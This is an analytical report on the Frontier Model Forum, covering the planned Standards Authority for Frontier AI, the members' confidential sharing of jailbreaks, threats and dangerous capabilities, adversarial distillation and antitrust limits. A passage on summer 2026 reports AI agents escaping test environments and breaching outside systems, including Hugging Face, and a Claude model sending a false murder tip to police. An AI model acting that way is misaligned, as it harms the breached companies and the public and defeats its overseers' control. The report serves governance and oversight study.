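In September 2026, three of the Forum's four founders, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were planning a new AI standards body. OpenAI confirmed this on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It does not seem to have launched by early December.

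The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July proposed a body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates US stockbrokers. FINRA answers to a federal agency, and the three companies wanted federal oversight for their body too. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plan for federal oversight stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration.

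Li Jia (2026), summarising The Information's story for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest list of what the authority would do. It would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The planners had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. They have not said what it could do to a company that broke its rules.

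The three companies do not seem to have explained publicly why they did not use the Forum. They may have thought it had fallen short. The planned authority would work on some of the same subjects, including outside testing and incident reporting, and companies satisfied with voluntary guidance would have little reason to build something stronger.

The other explanation is that the two bodies have different jobs. The Forum writes guidance and passes information between its members, whereas the authority would set standards and decide who is qualified to audit against them. Li also draws this contrast, describing the authority as better able to enforce standards and take part in testing. The Forum is badly placed to police its members because it depends on their fees and they appoint its board.

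The Forum's membership may also have been an obstacle. Meta has a seat on the board, and Li says Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had publicly opposed the White House's plan for a regulator. The planners don't expect the authority to assess Meta's models in its first round. Three companies that want binding standards would find it easier to start afresh than to persuade a reluctant fourth company.

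The second explanation, together with the problem of Meta, seems more likely than a judgment of the Forum's work. Even so, the plan suggests that three of the founders no longer think voluntary guidance is enough.

A new body would face the same doubts about its independence as the Forum. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), by three former officials and policy researchers, argues that no AI company's money should pay for defining what counts as safe. It also notes that FINRA's public governors must outnumber those from the industry. The Forum would fail both tests, and if the companies fund the new body, it will fail at least the first. Cohere's chief executive has accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, though Cohere came last in SaferAI's study. Someone who once worked with the Forum, quoted anonymously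 in Li's summary, doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, since companies and policymakers sometimes set one up in response to public worry.

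## Information sharing between companies

The Forum's founders described a disclosure process in October 2023, and the members formalized it in a signed agreement in March 2025. The Forum now reports that the agreement works and has made members' models safer, but it has published very little that outsiders could use to check these claims.

In its August 2024 update, the Frontier Model Forum gave no sign that an agreement was coming. It used "information-sharing" to mean telling the public and policymakers about its work, and it reported no channel between companies. But it seems to have already been building one. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, dated 28 March 2025, says that the Forum had spent the past year working out the scope and legal protections with members' experts and lawyers.

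The companies shared some information before the agreement. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats it had found, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. This was a modest start, since both companies were publishing the material anyway.

### How the agreement works

All six members signed. The agreement is voluntary, only members can take part, and it covers three kinds of information.

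| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended function | A new jailbreak |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it | Technical signs that identify an attacker |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | Helping someone to develop a biological weapon |

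The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page links to three documents about the agreement, but not to the agreement itself. The Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) describes the agreement most fully and lists nine permitted uses for shared information, all tied to safety and security. A company that receives a jailbreak from a rival may add it to its tests, or use it to strengthen its defences or generate training data to fix the weakness. Presumably it may not use what it learns about a rival's model to plan a competing product.

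The exchange is confidential, and the Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Its public descriptions don't cover what happens to a company that misuses the information. They also don't mention a minimum contribution, so a member could apparently sign and receive the others' warnings without sending any of its own.

Antitrust law restricts what competitors may arrange with each other, and the Forum's members compete fiercely. A warning about a dangerous capability can also reveal what an unreleased model can do and roughly when it will arrive. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, told companies that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to break it. According to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from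 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, the agencies made an exception for information that might expose business details or affect prices. In late 2024, while the Forum was still negotiating its agreement, the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which probably did not make the companies' lawyers any less cautious.

### The claim of success

In its December 2025 annual report, the Frontier Model Forum claimed to have developed an agreement and a mechanism for sharing information, but it did not say that anyone had used them. Eight weeks later, its progress update *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* said that members had "successfully shared" information in all three categories. The update mentioned security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols", and said that these had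 supported members' efforts to make their models safer.

The update has no counts, dates or cases. Its wording would be accurate whether all six companies exchanged warnings every week or two of them sent a handful of files in a year. In the May brief, the Forum claimed "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", again without an example.

To check these claims, an outsider would need:

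- the number of items shared in each category, and how many of the six companies contributed any;
- the usual delay between finding a problem and telling the others;
- the number of times a recipient changed a safeguard, a test or its training as a result;
- a few old cases in which every affected company has fixed the problem;
- confirmation from someone who works for neither the Forum nor its members.

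There are good reasons to keep some of this information private. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models is useful to attackers until the last company has fixed it, and a precise account of a dangerous capability may show people how to access it. Attackers who learn how they were detected will change their methods. The Forum also argues, plausibly, that companies will stop sharing if they fear penalties, lawsuits or the loss of a competitive advantage. For example, a table ranking members by the number of flaws they had disclosed would probably discourage them from disclosing more.

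But these are mostly reasons to keep the details secret. An annual total for each category would hardly help an attacker. The Forum can also describe old cases, as it did when it named Anthropic and OpenAI in its account of the notifications that came before the agreement.

The Forum said it had used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on "dual-use" prompts, which are requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. It planned to share more about these later in 2026, but warned that some of its tools would be too sensitive to publish.

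### Sharing data on copied models

The best outside evidence that members use the channel is Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (6 April 2026). It reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, the unauthorised copying of a model through its answers. The story relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

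Companies have a practical reason to cooperate on this. A developer that wants to copy a model needs a huge number of answers from it, and can spread its requests across many false accounts and several hosting companies, so that each company sees only part of the campaign. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and in one case a single network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

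CNAS suggests that companies turn suspicious signals into hashes, which are short codes they can compare without revealing the original text. If the same code appeared at two companies, both would know a campaign was probably under way. CNAS calls the Forum a "plausible foundation" for such a system but wants it to admit more companies first, because members would not see signals from a developer outside it, such as xAI. In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to try sharing with other frontier developers. In June it still named only its six members as parties to the agreement.

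Meserole's account of the work on copying is more modest than Bloomberg's. He told a congressional hearing on 4 June that members had taken a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that because of antitrust concerns they had not discussed how to counter it at all (Hendrix 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). The two accounts can both be true if companies exchange signs of copying but do not plan a joint response. The sharing may also have barely begun in April, since FDD described it that week as something the companies planned to do.

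This protects both the public and the companies' business. In its own brief, also called *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the Forum argued that a copy can acquire a model's capabilities without its safeguards. If the copier then releases its model for anyone to download, no company can monitor or block its use. This is a real danger when the capabilities include finding software flaws or helping with biological weapons, but less so when the copier mainly wants a cheaper assistant for office work.

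The commercial interest is just as clear. FDD points out that many of the leading Chinese models are free or cheaper than their American rivals, and CNAS notes that US developers' strategies depend on having more capable systems than their competitors. The Forum published its brief on 23 February 2026, the same day Anthropic publicly described the distillation campaigns against it. The timing suggests that the Forum's safety argument and its members' commercial complaint were linked, though it may be a coincidence. CNAS also concedes that nobody can yet directly measure how much Chinese models have gained from copying.

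The Bloomberg story is limited evidence about the agreement. It suggests that rivals will share information when a third party is taking something from all of them. A harder test would be whether a company tells its rivals about a dangerous flaw in its own model when doing so might embarrass the company or help its rivals.

### Is antitrust law really the obstacle?

In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), prepared for the same hearing, Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. He also advised policymakers to build on existing channels instead of creating new ones. This advice favours the Forum, which runs one of those channels. Elsewhere in the testimony, he said he would not advocate specific policies.

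Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes the fullest case that the law deters companies from sharing information. Researchers may need to warn a rival within days, but analyzing the antitrust risk is slow and depends on the facts of each case. The Federal Trade Commission often takes months to give an opinion. In 2015 Congress protected companies that share information about conventional cyber threats, but that law does not cover the current risks from AI. CNAS also cites the Stored Communications Act, which limits what providers may disclose about their customers' messages and records.

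The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bill that members of both parties introduced on 23 July 2026, would protect companies that share information about six kinds of severe AI risk. It would also let them coordinate delays in developing or releasing a model if they notified the Department of Justice first. A company that relied on this protection in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address those risks.

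The *Just Security* article acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may also discourage cooperation, though its writers advised the bill's sponsors and so have a stake in the argument. The legal worry is most convincing when companies want to act together, such as by refusing the same customers or delaying their releases. It is a less convincing reason not to discuss how to recognise a fraudulent account, since that information looks much like the cyber threat information that the agencies approved of sharing in 2014. Even so, a cautious company lawyer has little to gain from being the first to test whether such discussions are legal.

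### The incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into outside companies' systems, in some cases after escaping from a test environment. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Forum's agreement seems suited to such events, because its examples of capabilities of concern include cyber attacks and "model autonomy".

It is unclear whether any member used the channel to warn the others. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, says the public learned of the incidents from independent researchers, the AI companies' own disclosures, the companies that agents had breached, and government evaluators. A private warning would not appear among these public sources. It would still have been valuable, because public disclosure could be slow. The Associated Press's *A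 timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) records that a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 October, almost twelve weeks later.

In its May brief advising governments, the Forum distinguished voluntary sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after a serious event. It argued that less serious incidents and near misses generally belong in voluntary channels, and that using those channels should not trigger a duty to report, because companies would then limit what they shared.

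This is sensible up to a point, since trivial reports could overwhelm regulators. But according to GovAI, California officials said that even the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European authorities. If thresholds are that high, much of what governments need to know will be shared through voluntary channels, and governments don't have access to the Forum's. The Forum says it is exploring how to share information with governments. Its members can also do so individually, and several already have arrangements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

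### Members and their White House commitments

One outside study seems favourable to the Forum. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded 16 companies on the eight commitments the companies had made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point only for those its own public documents showed it had met. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on about 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The evidence runs to the end of 2024.

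The average score was 53%. The Forum's six members scored highest: OpenAI at 83%, Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77%, Microsoft at 73%, and Amazon and Meta at 67% each. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies, which ranged from 13% (Apple) to 53% (IBM). Members still had weak spots, such as Meta's score of zero for protecting its model weights.

Four of the indicators concern information sharing.

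| Indicator | All companies (16) | Forum members (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Shares non-public information with other companies | 9 | 6 |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 | 2 |
| Belongs to a forum or mechanism for sharing | 16 | 6 |
| That forum shares information on risks | 7 | 6 |

Every company got the point for belonging to a forum because all of them had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Wang and colleagues found no clear evidence that consortium members shared information on risks, so they awarded the last point largely for membership of the Frontier Model Forum. This makes comparing Forum members with other companies slightly circular, but it affects only one of 30 indicators. Without that indicator, the Forum members' lead would shrink from about 34 percentage points to 32.

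The larger problem is that the Forum selects its members partly for the behaviour the study measures. Applicants must already have a safety record, so they would probably have scored well without joining. Members are also large developers with the staff to publish a great deal, and some of the commitments made little sense for companies that mostly don't build models.

All six members were also in the first group of companies to sign the commitments, in July 2023. That group averaged 69%, and the companies that signed in September averaged 45%. Inflection, the only company in the first group outside the Forum, scored 37%, so signing early did not guarantee a high score. But one company is far too few to separate the effect of membership from the effects of size, resources and early commitment. To show that the Forum improved its members' conduct, a study would at least have to compare their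 conduct before and after they joined.

The study also can't show whether the information-sharing agreement works, because its evidence ends three months before the members signed it. Before signing, the members had already received credit for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks, though the Forum had arranged only some preliminary briefings at the time.
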